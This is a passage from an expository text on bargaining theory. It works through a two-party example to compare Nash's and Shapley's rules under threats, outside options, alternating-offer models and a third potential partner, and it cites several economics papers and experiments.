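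The weights can come from patience. In the haggling model where each period of delay reduced Ana's share by 2% and Ben's by 1%, she got about 34 of the 100, close to what a weight of one third would give her. The weights can also come from the number of people behind each party. If Ana speaks for two partners, the project needs both of them as well as Ben, and the weights are two to one, then Ana's side gets 66.7. The ordinary Shapley value of the game among the three people gives each of them a third, so Ana's side again gets 66.7. Treating her side as a single party gives it 50. Someone therefore has to decide whether to count people or sides before applying either rule.

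A weight of two thirds for Ana also produces exactly the split that Ben's square-root utility produced. This is no accident. Maximizing $x\sqrt{y}$ is the same as maximizing $x^{2/3}y^{1/3}$, so an observer who sees Ana leave with 66.7 can't tell whether Ben dislikes risk or is simply the weaker bargainer. The two explanations do come apart if Ben has something to fall back on. If he could make 20 alone and Ana nothing, a weight of one third would give him 46.7, while the square-root utility would give him 55.6, because with 20 safe he has less to fear from a breakdown. (With equal weights and linear utility he would get 60.)

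Weights should come from evidence of this sort, gathered before anyone looks at the division. Any division that leaves both parties a gain can be produced by some weight, so a weight chosen afterwards does not explain the division.

### Threats that cost something to carry out

In the earlier project, neither Ana nor Ben can make anything alone, both value money linearly, and their weights are equal. Suppose Ana can now destroy goods of Ben's that are worth 50 if the talks fail, at a cost of 10 to herself.

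Game theorists also call a player's stand-alone worth the security level, because the player can be sure of getting it. Ana can be sure of 0 by leaving Ben's goods alone. Ben can be sure only of −50, because he can't stop her. The surplus is then $100 - 0 + 50 = 150$. Adding half of it to each security level gives Ana 75 and Ben 25.

This calculation leaves out the 10 that wrecking Ben's goods would cost Ana, so the split would be 75 and 25 even if wrecking them cost her 1,000. Her security level is what she gets when she acts in her own interest, and so doesn't wreck anything, while Ben's is what he gets when she does whatever is worst for him. She can't do both, so no outcome leaves her with 0 and Ben with −50.

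Kalai and Kalai make the same point with a pair of games in which only one player has a choice. That player, the chooser, picks either 2 for each player or a punishment that leaves the other player with nothing. In the first game the punishment does not lower the chooser's own payoff, and in the second it brings the chooser a large loss. Security levels give the chooser 3 out of the total of 4 in both games. Kalai and Kalai's own solution gives the chooser 3 in the first game and 2 in the second.

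Once the talks have failed, wrecking costs Ana 10 and gains her nothing, so if she can't commit to it in advance, Ben has no reason to believe she will do it. The disagreement point is then $(0, 0)$, and both rules give Ana and Ben 50 each.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to parties who can bind themselves. Each first commits to a threat, meaning what it will do if there is no agreement. The two threats together fix the disagreement point, and the parties then divide the gain by the 1950 solution. With money as the measure, Ana receives

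$$50 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_A - d_B),$$

so she chooses her threat to make the difference $d_A - d_B$ as large as possible, and Ben tries to make it as small as possible. Leaving his goods alone makes the difference 0. Wrecking them makes it $-10 + 50 = 40$. Ana therefore commits to wrecking, and the disagreement point is $(-10, -50)$. The surplus over that point is 160, so she gets $-10 + 80 = 70$ and Ben gets $-50 + 80 = 30$. Since they agree, she never touches his goods.

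Ana's share rises by half a unit for each unit of damage she can threaten to do to Ben, and falls by half a unit for each unit she would lose by carrying out the threat. The threat therefore helps her only if it would hurt Ben more than it would hurt her. If she would lose 50 or more, she would not make the threat, and the split would be even.

Harsanyi corrected Shapley's rule in the corresponding way, by changing the worths. A coalition and the players outside it each choose a threat, trying to make their own side's payoff minus the other side's as large as possible. The coalition's modified worth is what it would receive if both sides carried out their threats. The modified worths are −10 for Ana, −50 for Ben and 100 for the pair, so Shapley's formula gives Ana $\tfrac{1}{2}(-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 + 50) = 70$. Unlike the two security levels, −10 and −50 come from the same outcome, so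 the calculation now includes Ana's loss from carrying out her threat.

In *Games of threats*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2018) record only how far each coalition comes out ahead of everyone else, instead of giving the two sides separate worths. This number is 40 for Ana alone, −40 for Ben alone and 100 for the pair, since nobody is left outside it. A player's value is an average of these numbers over the coalitions that include the player. Ana's is the average of 40 and 100, which is 70, and Ben's is the average of −40 and 100, which is 30. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) develops a value for any number of players that agrees with the solution of Shapley, Nash and Harsanyi when everyone is fully informed.

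### The cooperative-competitive value

Kalai and Kalai reach 70 and 30 by a different calculation. They write every pair of payoffs $(a, b)$ as a part the players share and a part over which they are opposed:

$$(a, b) = \left(\tfrac{a+b}{2},\, \tfrac{a+b}{2}\right) + \left(\tfrac{a-b}{2},\, \tfrac{b-a}{2}\right).$$

| Outcome | Ana, Ben | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| They complete the project and split the cash | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
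| No deal, and Ana does nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| No deal, and Ana wrecks Ben's goods | −10, −50 | −30, −30 | 20, −20 |

In the shared part, Ana and Ben have the same interests, so the solution is the best outcome, 50 for each. In the opposed part, whatever one gains the other loses. Such games have a definite value by von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Here it is 20, the most Ana can guarantee herself. Adding the two parts gives $50 + 20 = 70$ for Ana and $50 - 20 = 30$ for Ben. This split is called the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value.

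For the hot-dog vendors, half of the best total is 340. If both go to the beach, the first vendor earns 200 more than the second, so the opposed part is worth 100 to him. The coco value is therefore 440 and 240, the same split as before. The first vendor's "threat" is just to sell hot dogs at the beach, which he would do anyway without an agreement. Kalai and Kalai point out that with side payments, the theories of Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten all lead to this value, though they can diverge without side payments.

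When both players know all the payoffs, the coco value follows from five conditions, none of which mentions threats:

- The players reach the largest possible total.
- Adding a fixed sum to all of one player's payoffs raises that player's value by the same sum and leaves the other's alone.
- An extra option never lowers its owner's value.
- An option that only mixes existing options changes nothing.
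- A player who gets more than the other in every outcome has a value at least as large as the other's.

Adapting Kalai and Kalai's proof to Ana and Ben shows how these conditions force 70 and 30. Subtracting 70 from all of Ana's payoffs and 30 from all of Ben's makes the wrecking outcome −80 for each and the best total 0. Giving Ben an extra option that leaves both with exactly 0, whatever Ana does, can't lower his value. The best total is still 0, so it can't raise hers. Removing all of Ana's options except wrecking Ben's goods can't raise her value either. The only outcomes left are −80 for each and 0 for each. The two now always do equally well and their values add up to 0, so each value must be 0. Ana's value before their options changed was therefore at least 0, which means at least 70 in the original game. The same steps with Ben, who can always refuse to work on the project, show that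 he gets at least 30. Since the two values add up to 100, Ana gets exactly 70 and Ben exactly 30.

Unequal weights make threats more powerful. Kalai and Kalai mention that an arbitrator might want to divide the total unequally. If Ana has a weight of two thirds, her threat leaves the surplus at 160 but gives her $-10 + 106.7 = 96.7$ and Ben 3.3. Her threat would then be worth making even if it hurt her somewhat more than him. The fifth condition fails for every weight except one half, so no unequal version has the same support as the coco value.

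### The objection that these rules reward threats

Ana gets 20 more than in the peaceful case for a power that creates nothing. Whether or not that is just, it gives her a reason to acquire more of that power. If she could raise the damage from 50 to 80 without raising her cost, her share would go from 70 to 85. She would pay up to 15 for that increase, and Ben would pay up to 15 to prevent it. Whatever they spend on this comes out of the 100 they could have shared. A community that settled its disputes by such a rule would encourage its members to prepare fallbacks that hurt others.

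Kalai and Kalai consider a milder case, in which a woman decides whether to water a lawn. Watering it is worth 1 to her, net of her effort, and 5 to her neighbour. She would water it without being paid, but the coco value gives them 3 each, so he has to pay her 2. If she left the grass dry, she would lose 1 and he would lose 5, and the rule treats that as a threat.

They defend this by imagining that both neighbours own the lawn and each has a sprinkler. One of them waters, the other pays 2, and both end up with 3. If his sprinkler breaks and the rule then gives her 1 and him 5, he does better than he did with a working sprinkler, so each neighbour would want to break their own first. The condition that an extra option never lowers its owner's value rules this out. Kalai and Kalai add that both neighbours can make commitments. He might walk away and count on her watering the lawn, but she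 could first tell her gardener to water it only if the neighbour pays 4, and then she would get 5. In their view, an arbitrated value has to balance such competing commitments. They concede that if she owns the lawn and he merely enjoys looking at it, her demand for payment may be unfair, and 1 for her and 5 for him may be the more reasonable result.

The sprinkler argument is a good reason to reward people for being able to do something useful, but a weaker reason to reward Ana, whose extra option is useful to nobody. One could apply the condition only to productive options, and then the proof would no longer yield 70. But it is hard to say which options are productive and which are destructive. Not watering a shared lawn could count as withholding a favour or as damaging the neighbour's property, and the payoffs are the same either way.

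Another reply is that the payoffs should already include whatever deters people from carrying out threats. If hurting Ben would weigh on Ana as heavily as losing another 40, carrying out her threat would cost her 50, as much as it costs him, so the threat would gain her nothing. A fine of 40 would have the same effect, and a fine of 20 would cut her share from 70 to 60. On this view, people find the 70–30 split ugly because the example leaves out conscience and the law, and the same rule would give the split without threats if the payoffs included them.

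That reply is convincing if the aim is to work out what Ana's position is worth, given what she can do and what it would cost her. But an arbitrator's rule also affects which powers people acquire. If the arbitrator announces that she will ignore the power to wreck, Ana has no reason to pay for the means to do it, as long as she can't get more by refusing arbitration. If Ana can refuse and still commit herself to the threat, she expects 70 from dealing with Ben directly and will not accept 50 from an arbitrator. Kalai and Kalai designed their arbitration to be voluntary, and an arbitrator who can't compel the parties would have to take Ana's threat into account.

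## What a party could earn elsewhere

A studio offers Ana a job that would pay her 40. She can't take it and also work with Ben, so the job is an outside option, something she can get by leaving the negotiation. The rest is as in the basic project: together they can make 100, both value money linearly, and neither can damage the other. The studio pays Ana 40 if she takes the job, but it is not a player in the game.

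The division of the 100 depends on whether the 40 from the job counts as Ana's stand-alone worth and her disagreement payoff. If it does, the surplus is 60, and both rules give her $40 + 30 = 70$ and Ben 30. If it doesn't, both rules give them 50 each. Counting the job therefore moves 20 from Ben to Ana, whichever rule is used.

Ignoring the job can't be right in general. If the studio offers 60, Ana will refuse 50 and take the job, and she and Ben will lose a project that would have brought in 40 more than the job pays. Counting the job is also open to doubt. When the studio offers 40, the formula gives Ana the full 40 plus half of the remaining 60, as if she kept the 40 either way, but she never receives the studio's money if she works with Ben. Ben could argue that a job she isn't going to take shouldn't cost him 20, as long as he pays her more than the studio would. Ana could answer that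 giving up 40 is a cost of the project like any other, so only the remaining 60 is a joint gain.

### Alternatives worth more than the project

Let the studio raise its offer to 70, and let another employer offer Ben 50. Apart they would earn 120, so they shouldn't do the project at all. Shapley's formula, with worths of 70, 50 and 100, nevertheless gives Ana

$$70 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(100 - 70 - 50) = 60$$

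and Ben 40. Each gets 10 less than they would by leaving. In Nash's problem, no split gives Ana at least 70 and Ben at least 50, so there is no gain to divide and the rule selects nothing.

Nash's condition that neither party may end up below the disagreement point is essential here. Without it, the product $(x - 70)(50 - x)$ is largest at $x = 60$, where both gains are −10 and multiply to +100. This gives Shapley's division of 60 and 40, which both parties would reject.

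The Shapley calculation goes wrong by setting the pair's worth at 100. A coalition's worth is what it can secure, and Ana and Ben can secure 120 by agreeing to go their separate ways. With $v(AB) = 120$ the surplus is zero, and the Shapley value is 70 for Ana and 50 for Ben. Game theorists call a characteristic function superadditive if any two separate groups are worth at least as much together as apart. Worths of 70, 50 and 100 fail that condition, an easy mistake to make if one takes the pair's worth directly from the sale price.

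### Walking out, and being cut off

When the parties' alternatives add up to less than the project brings in, there is still the question of whether to include them in the calculation. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, approached it by considering two reasons why bargainers settle, impatience and the risk that the talks break down. They built a model of alternating offers for each. In both models, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small. But the utilities and the disagreement point that belong in Nash's formula depend on whether that pressure comes from impatience or from the risk of breakdown.

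*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), distinguishes three ways in which two people can fail to agree. They may go on talking forever, an outside event may end the talks, or one of them may walk out. Each kind of failure has its own pair of payoffs, and the term "disagreement point", used loosely, may refer to any of the three pairs.

The first case is impatience, as in the earlier haggling model with $\delta = 0.99$, where each period of delay reduces the value of a payoff by 1%. If Ana and Ben talked forever, both would get nothing. Suppose Ana can leave and take the studio's 40 whenever she has just refused an offer.

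1. Without the job, Ben would offer her 49.75, because she could refuse, propose next, and keep 50.25 one period later.
2. If she refuses his 49.75 now, she can leave with 40 or stay and get the equivalent of 49.75. She stays.
3. Ben can work this out, so a threat to leave doesn't move him, and he offers 49.75 as before.

The job has no effect on the split, and neither does any other job that pays less than 49.75. If the studio offers 60, Ana would turn down 49.75 and take the job, so Ben has to give her 60. He doesn't have to give her more. If she refused the 60 and made a counteroffer, she would have to offer Ben 39.6, because he could keep 40 a period later, which is worth 39.6 to him. She would then get 60.4 one period later, which is worth 59.8 now, less than the 60 she refused. So Ana gets 60 and Ben gets 40.

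Osborne (2018), in the lecture slides *ECO2030*, gives the general result when one party has an outside option. If the option pays less than the party would get without it, the equilibrium is the same as if the option didn't exist. If it pays more, the other party offers exactly the value of the option.

The economist Abhinay Muthoo gives the example of an academic who is negotiating her wage with one university and holds a fixed offer from another. In the impatience model, the rival offer affects her wage only if it is higher than what she could have negotiated without it, and then she gets exactly the rival wage.

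The other model removes impatience. Ana and Ben don't mind waiting, but after every refusal there is a small chance $\alpha$ that something ends the talks for good. The customer might buy elsewhere, say. Ana then takes the job at 40, and Ben gets nothing. Let Ana receive $x$ when she makes the offer and $y$ when Ben makes it. Whoever responds must be just indifferent between accepting and taking the risk of refusing:

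$$y = (1-\alpha)\,x + 40\alpha, \qquad 100 - x = (1-\alpha)\,(100 - y).$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, Ana gets 70.15 when she proposes and 69.85 when Ben does. As $\alpha$ shrinks, both payoffs approach 70, the result of using the breakdown payoffs as the disagreement point. Osborne calls this "split the difference".

Under an even split, Ana would fall from 50 to 40 if the talks collapsed, and Ben would fall from 50 to nothing. Ana has much less to lose, so she can hold out for more. With 70 for Ana and 30 for Ben, each would lose 30 from a collapse.

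The models differ in whether Ana chooses to leave. In the impatience model she could take the job at any time but would be worse off if she did, so Ben has no reason to fear it, just as he had no reason to fear a threat to wreck his goods that she couldn't commit to. In the breakdown model the talks can end without her choosing to leave. Ben would lose more than she would if that happened, and that difference is worth 20 to her.

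| Ana's job pays | Job as disagreement point (Ana, Ben) | Job as floor (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 40 | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |
| 60 | 80, 20 | 60, 40 |
| 80 | 90, 10 | 80, 20 |

Real negotiators usually face some of both pressures. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues give the formula for that case. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which breakdowns occur and $\rho$ the rate at which both parties discount the future. In the limit of very quick offers, Ana's disagreement payoff is

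$$d_A = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \rho} \times 40.$$

If the two rates are equal, $d_A$ is 20, and Ana gets 60 and Ben 40. As the risk of breakdown becomes small relative to impatience, $d_A$ approaches 0 and the split approaches 50 each. As that risk becomes large relative to impatience, $d_A$ approaches 40 and the split approaches 70 for Ana and 30 for Ben. The two columns of the table are therefore the ends of a range, and where a negotiation falls between them depends on $\lambda$ and $\rho$. Their formula also gives the more patient party a larger weight, but that effect fades as breakdown becomes the dominant risk.

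The utilities in Nash's formula have to express attitudes to risk if breakdown is a real danger, and attitudes to delay if the main pressure to settle comes from waiting. Ben got only a third of the money under Nash's rule when he would take a certain 25 over a coin toss for 100, but that result assumes that the talks might break down. If nothing can end the talks, and a month's delay reduces the value of any sum by the same percentage for Ben as for Ana, they split the money evenly, however much he hates gambling.

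### What counts while the talks go on

In the impatience model, the disagreement point is what the parties get while they keep talking. So far that has been nothing. Suppose the project would bring in 100 a month once it started. Until then Ana earns 20 a month from private lessons, which she would have to give up when the project starts, and Ben earns nothing. The disagreement point is then $(20, 0)$, and Ana gets 60 a month and Ben 40. The studio's offer of 40 a month still doesn't affect the split, because Ana's 60 is better.

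A job worth 20 thus raises Ana's share by 10 if she can hold it during the talks, but a job worth 40 doesn't raise it if she has to leave the talks to take the job. Binmore and colleagues conclude that the disagreement point in wage disputes should be each side's income during the strike. This would include payments from the union's strike fund and the firm's sales from its warehouse. What the workers could earn at other firms would matter only if it were more than the wage they could get by striking. According to the survey, economists who model wage talks commonly ignore timing and use pay at outside jobs as the disagreement point.

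The floor is less secure than the table suggests, because it depends on who may leave and when. In the version above, Ana can leave only after hearing an offer from Ben, so he always has a last chance to keep her. Avner Shaked studied what happens if a bargainer can leave right after the other side refuses. He had telephone deals in mind, where a trader can name a price, call it final and hang up. In some of that model's equilibria the other side believes the threat, and in others it doesn't, so the theory no longer predicts one split. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options from a somewhat different model, and the survey describes this difference as worrying.

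Commitment changes the result too. In Nash's 1953 demand game, neither party can make another offer after their demands prove incompatible, so each is left with whatever it has without a deal. With a little uncertainty about the total, that game leads to a split of 70 and 30. In an actual negotiation, the result depends on whether a refusal leads to another offer or ends the talks. Between a firm and its present staff, it nearly always leads to another offer. In a sealed bid for a house, it may well end the talks.

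### How the two rules can represent a floor

Nash's rule handles both cases. In the breakdown case, the 40 goes into the disagreement point. In the impatience case, the disagreement point stays at $(0, 0)$, and we remove every agreement that gives Ana less than the job would. If the job is worth 40, the even split is still available, and it remains the solution by independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that removing unchosen agreements changes nothing. If the job is worth 60, the even split is gone, and the remaining agreement with the largest product gives Ana 60 and Ben 40. Ben's earlier objection to the axiom was that a cap on Ana's share should weaken her. The haggling model gives a reason to accept the axiom for outside options, since a job that Ana won't take doesn't improve her bargaining position.

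Shapley's rule ignores this distinction. The characteristic function contains one number for Ana alone, defined as what she can secure by herself, which is 40. The Shapley value therefore gives Ana 70 and Ben 30, whether she may choose the job or would take it only if a breakdown forced her to. Outside options are therefore another case where the two rules give two parties different splits, even though Ana and Ben have cash and value it linearly.

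No regular adjustment of the stand-alone worth fixes this. In Shapley's formula, each extra unit of $v(A)$ adds half a unit to Ana's share. When the option is treated as a floor, an extra unit adds nothing until the option reaches 50, after which each extra unit adds a full unit. One could enter 20 for a job that pays 60 and get the correct shares of 60 and 40, but choosing 20 requires knowing the answer beforehand.

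The floor also conflicts with additivity. Suppose Ana has a job offer of 60 if she stays out of the first project, and she and Ben have a second project, also worth 100, with no job attached. If they negotiate the projects separately, she gets 60 from the first because of the floor and 50 from the second, for a total of 110. If they negotiate both as one package, and she can take the job only by leaving the package, her floor of 60 is below half of 200, so she gets 100. Additivity requires the two totals to be equal. Someone who thinks bargaining works like the impatience model therefore has a reason to reject additivity, Shapley's weakest axiom. A defender can reply that the value is an advance estimate and was never meant to describe one procedure.

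### A laboratory test

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested two ways of predicting how outside options affect a deal. They thought economists had often been naive in using outside options as the disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. The alternative prediction came from optimal play in a strategic model, where an option has no effect on the deal unless the bargainer would otherwise go elsewhere. The strategic prediction performed well compared with the conventional one.

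The two predictions coincide when the option is zero. For a pie of 100, the gap between them grows to 25 when the option is worth 50, where the convention gives the option's owner 75 and the strategic model gives 50. Above that the gap narrows, to 5 for an option of 90. A test can therefore distinguish the two most clearly when the option is worth about half the pie, and hardly at all when it is very small or very large.

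The result is good evidence against the convention when people can choose whether to leave. It is weaker evidence that they reason the way the model's players do. People who like even splits, and give more only when the other person would otherwise leave, would produce the same shares as the strategic model, 50 and 50 with a job at 40 and 60 and 40 with a job at 60. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, found that bargainers respond less to their bargaining position than theory predicts, which is consistent with a pull towards the even split.

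### Paying for a better alternative

If an outside option can raise Ana's share, she has a reason to pay for one even if she never means to use it. Suppose that Ana and Ben can each pay 10 for an outside option worth 40, and that these options count as disagreement payoffs. The table shows what each ends up with after subtracting any such payment, with Ana's amount listed first.

| | Ben doesn't buy | Ben buys |
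|---|---|---|
| Ana doesn't buy | 50, 50 | 30, 60 |
| Ana buys | 60, 30 | 40, 40 |

Ana is 10 better off if she buys an alternative job, whatever Ben does, and the same is true of Ben. So both buy, their alternatives cancel out, and they split the 100 evenly after spending a total of 20 on jobs that neither takes. Both would be better off if neither could buy an alternative.

If the alternative only sets a floor, neither party buys one, because 40 is less than the 50 they would each get anyway. This gives an arbitrator a reason to prefer the floor, but only when the alternatives are modest. Once Ana's option is above 50, each further unit adds a full unit to her share under the floor and only half a unit under the other treatment. Improving a job offer from 60 to 70 then raises her share by 10 instead of 5, so the floor gives her a stronger incentive to improve an offer that is already good.

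Firms face the same temptation. *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior* (Morita and Servátka, 2018) takes an example from a 1978 paper by Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian. A publisher that depends on a printing company may keep its own press standing by just to strengthen its bargaining position, though the press adds nothing to their trade. One traditional remedy is for the two firms to merge, which makes sense if merging costs less than the waste it prevents.

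Morita and Servátka tested whether people behave this way. A seller and a buyer could share a gain of 100. The seller first decided whether to pay 10 for an outside option worth 25, 35 or 65, depending on the session. The buyer then made a single offer. If the seller refused it, the buyer got nothing, and the seller got the value of the outside option, or nothing if they hadn't bought it.

If both parties care only about money, a seller without an option accepts anything, so the buyer offers practically nothing. A seller with an option accepts only offers that at least match it. Buying an option therefore nets the seller 15, 25 or 55, so every seller should buy one, even though this cuts the total from 100 to 90. Even the option worth 25 raises the buyer's offer by its full value, because the seller can't make a counteroffer. If the two alternated offers, the seller could expect about 50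 without any option, and only the option worth 65 would be worth buying.

The researchers expected buyers to be more generous than that, but less so if they thought the seller was being opportunistic. They predicted that the more valuable the option a seller bought, the less the buyer would add on top of it, and that the more valuable the option a seller had declined to buy, the more the buyer would offer in return.

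The data supported the first prediction for all three options. For the second, buyers offered more to sellers who had passed up an option of 65 than to those who had passed up 25 or 35, but they didn't distinguish between 25 and 35.

Buyers may pay a smaller premium on top of a larger option without being annoyed, because a buyer who has to pay 65 just to get a deal has less left to be generous with. So Morita and Servátka ran a second experiment. In one version the seller chose whether to buy an option and which of the three to get. In the other a computer decided at random. The premium shrank as the option grew in both versions, so much of the effect came from the changed situation and not from resentment. Comparing the two versions at the same option suggested that buyers saw the purchase as opportunistic only when the option was worth 65, perhaps because only that option puts an even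 split out of the buyer's reach.

If a seller expects to lose goodwill by shopping for alternatives, the waste may be smaller than the theory predicts, and a merger to prevent it may be unnecessary. Morita and Servátka are cautious about extending this to large firms, where managers bargain with other people's money and may take such manoeuvres less personally.

### Alternatives that nobody will choose

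When an outside option serves only as a floor, an option that its owner won't take has no effect on the shares. *Bargaining with transfers* (Curello and Jindani, 2025) proposes a rule under which such an option does affect the shares. In its example, two neighbouring towns want to build a park together, which costs 10 at either of two sites. Site A is worth 10 to Town 1 and 5 to Town 2, and site B is worth 5 to Town 1 and 8 to Town 2. Site A has the larger total value, 15 against 13, so the towns should build there and settle their shares in cash.

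With cash payments, Nash's rule depends only on the total of 15. Each town gets 7.5, pays half the cost and is left with 2.5. Site B has no influence on the split. Curello and Jindani think it should have some, because Town 2 could reasonably have hoped for that plan.

In their rule, each party makes a claim based on the plan that suits it best. A claim is the party's own benefit from that plan plus $t$ times the plan's total benefit, where $t$ is a number that someone has to choose and that makes inefficient plans count for less. For two parties the rule gives party $i$

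$$\tfrac{1}{2}M + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(c_i - c_j),$$

where $M$ is the largest total and $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the two claims. With $t = 0$ the towns claim 10 and 8. Town 1 gets 8.5 and Town 2 gets 6.5, and after each pays 5 they have 3.5 and 1.5. With $t = 1$ the claims are 25 and 21, and the towns end up with 4.5 and 0.5. From $t = 1.5$ on, Town 2's best claim comes from site A as well, so site B drops out, and the result is 5 and nothing.

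Their proof that only this family of rules meets the requirements relies mainly on two conditions. One is a version of additivity for bargaining problems. The other, which they call inverse monotonicity, is that adding a plan can't help a party that would get less from it than it was already going to get. Under Nash's independence axiom, an added plan can change the outcome only to an agreement that wasn't possible before. When the parties can pay each other in cash, a plan with a smaller total than the best existing plan makes no new agreement possible, so it can't change the outcome.

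A rule that rewards unchosen plans also rewards people for inventing them. Suppose Town 2 draws up a site C, which is worth 10 to itself and nothing to Town 1. Nobody would build there, but with $t = 0$ it raises Town 2's claim from 8 to 10, and the towns end up with 2.5 each, a gain of 1 for Town 2. With $t = 1$ Town 2 gains nothing, because site C would support a claim of only 20, and site B already supports 21. A larger $t$ gives less reward for such plans, but it also gives less weight to site B, which was a serious proposal.

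Their rule is for decisions that both parties have to make together, and for simplicity it leaves out disagreement points. Applying it unchanged to Ana's job would give the wrong result. Suppose Ana and Ben each receive half of the project's cash before any payment between them, and the studio offers Ana 60. With $t = 0$, her claim is 60 and Ben's is 50, so the rule gives her 55. That is less than the studio's offer, so she takes the job.

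## What changes when a third party could join

So far, anyone else who might have worked with Ana has entered the calculation only as a number. If that person becomes a player, Ana and Ben are no longer the only pair that can produce something.

Suppose now that Carl can do Ben's part of the project, but less well. Ana and Carl would make 80, while Ana and Ben make 100. All three together would also make 100, because only one helper is needed. Ana can make nothing alone, and Ben and Carl can make nothing without her. For Shapley's rule, the three can now join in six different orders.

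| Order | Ana adds | Ben adds | Carl adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carl | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Ana, Carl, Ben | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Ben, Ana, Carl | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, Carl, Ana | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Carl, Ana, Ben | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Carl, Ben, Ana | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 63.3 | 23.3 | 13.3 |

For three people, Nash's rule maximizes the product of three gains. With a disagreement point of zero for everyone, each gets 33.3. The 80 does not affect this result, which would be the same if Carl could contribute nothing. But Ana and Ben would get 66.7 together, when they could get 100 without Carl. Equal thirds make sense if any deal needs all three signatures. No pair could then make anything, and the Shapley value would also be 33.3 each.

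The core, the set of divisions that no group can improve on by leaving, gives a third answer. Ana and Ben must get at least 100 together, which leaves nothing for Carl. Ana and Carl must get at least 80 together, so Ana gets at least 80 and Ben at most 20. The Shapley value lies outside the core here because it gives Ana and Ben only 86.7 together. Manea explains that it always lies in the core when no player's contribution shrinks as the group grows. This game doesn't meet that condition, because Carl adds 80 to Ana alone but nothing to Ana and Ben.

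The core can also be empty. In an example of Serrano's, any two of three people can take 100 and share it. Every division of the 100 among the three then leaves some pair with less than 100, and that pair can do better by leaving. The Shapley value still gives each person 33.3.

### Why Shapley's rule pays Carl

Carl gets 13.3 even though he does nothing in the project. One justification is that he improves Ana's position, since she would get 50 without him. Manea shows that the Shapley value is the only rule under which any two players gain or lose the same amount from each other's presence. Ana and Carl each gain 13.3 from the other's presence. Ben and Carl each lose 26.7, because Ben would get 50 without Carl, and Carl would get 40 without Ben.

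*Reconciling marginalism with the core in two-sided markets with money* (Van den Brink, Núñez and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which a seller has one item and two buyers value it at 1 and 2. The buyer who values it at 1 gets nothing in the core, but every rule based on marginal contributions pays that buyer something, because a rival bidder improves the seller's bargaining position.

Shapley and Shubik (1972), in *The Assignment Game I*, found the same pattern in a horse market that the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk made up in the nineteenth century. Five horses are sold, at a price between $21 and $21.50. A sixth buyer, who values a horse at $21, buys nothing and gets nothing in the core. If he left the market, though, the lowest possible price would fall to $20. Shapley and Shubik call his presence a service to some of the traders and ask what it is worth. The core doesn't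 measure this, because it depends on what a group can achieve by itself and not on what its members can prevent. They also warn that rules against collusion, or simply the cost of bargaining, may stop such a buyer from collecting anything.

Carl would get the money only if someone gave it to him, and the procedure in *Bargaining and value* shows when that could happen. As Serrano describes it, a randomly chosen player proposes a division, which takes effect only if everyone else accepts it. In the simplest version, a proposer whose offer is refused leaves with nothing, and the others continue without them.

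- If Ana proposes, she keeps all 100, because Ben and Carl can make nothing without her.
- If Ben proposes and someone refuses, Ana and Carl will share 80 evenly. He therefore has to offer them 40 each and keeps 20.
- If Carl proposes and someone refuses, Ana and Ben will share 100 evenly. He has to offer them 50 each and keeps nothing.

Each case has a one-third chance, so the average shares are 63.3, 23.3 and 13.3. Carl gets money only in the case where Ben needs his consent. If Ben could sign with Ana alone, he would have no reason to pay Carl and would offer Ana more instead. The core is therefore the better prediction when pairs can make private deals. The Shapley value is more plausible when everyone has to agree, even though a pair could do the work.

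### Carl as Ana's alternative

One could avoid the three-party calculation by leaving Carl out of the game and treating what Ana would get from him as her stand-alone worth. Splitting the surplus equally then gives her 50 plus half of that amount.

| Ana would get from Carl | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 26.7 | 63.3 | 36.7 |
| 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 80 | 90 | 10 |

The second row gives Ana her three-party Shapley value, but it gives Ben 13.3 more than his because the shortcut leaves out Carl's payment. The worths provide no particular reason to choose 26.7, which is a third of what Ana and Carl could make.

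An even split with Carl would give Ana 40, but that ignores Ben. If she can get 70 from Ben, she can use that as her fallback with Carl, and splitting the remaining 10 brings his offer to 75. With 75 as her fallback, she gets 87.5 from Ben. Carl can't match that because he can pay at most 80, and with 80 as her fallback she gets 90 from Ben. The division of 90 and 10 is also the midpoint of the core, known as the fair-division point. If Carl's best offer only sets a minimum for Ana's share, like the studio's job in the impatience model, Ana gets 80 and Ben gets 20, which is the division in the core that is best for Ben.

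Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend Nash's rule to account for pairs. The rule still subtracts only each person's own disagreement payoff. What a group could get by leaving matters only if it rules out the division the rule would otherwise choose. A group that leaves must divide its proceeds by the same rule, so Ana and Ben would get 50 each if they left together, and Ana and Carl 40 each. Once Ana has 50, she can't gain by leaving with either of them, and the rule splits the rest equally, so Ben and Carl get 25 each.

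Vohra and Ray describe the ethic behind this as getting as close to equality as the threat of people leaving allows. But Ben could offer Ana 60 and keep 40, and both would be better off than with 50 and 25. Their theory excludes this offer because it requires a breakaway pair to split evenly, which is a strong assumption when two people can sign a contract for an uneven split. If pairs can divide their proceeds as they like, only core allocations remain, and Carl gets nothing.

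### Several recommenders

In the recommendation example, a seller with a margin of 100 had a 0.2 chance of making a sale. If one recommender raises that chance by 0.3 and another raises it by 0.1, the three together can expect 60. The seller alone can expect 20, so the surplus is 40.

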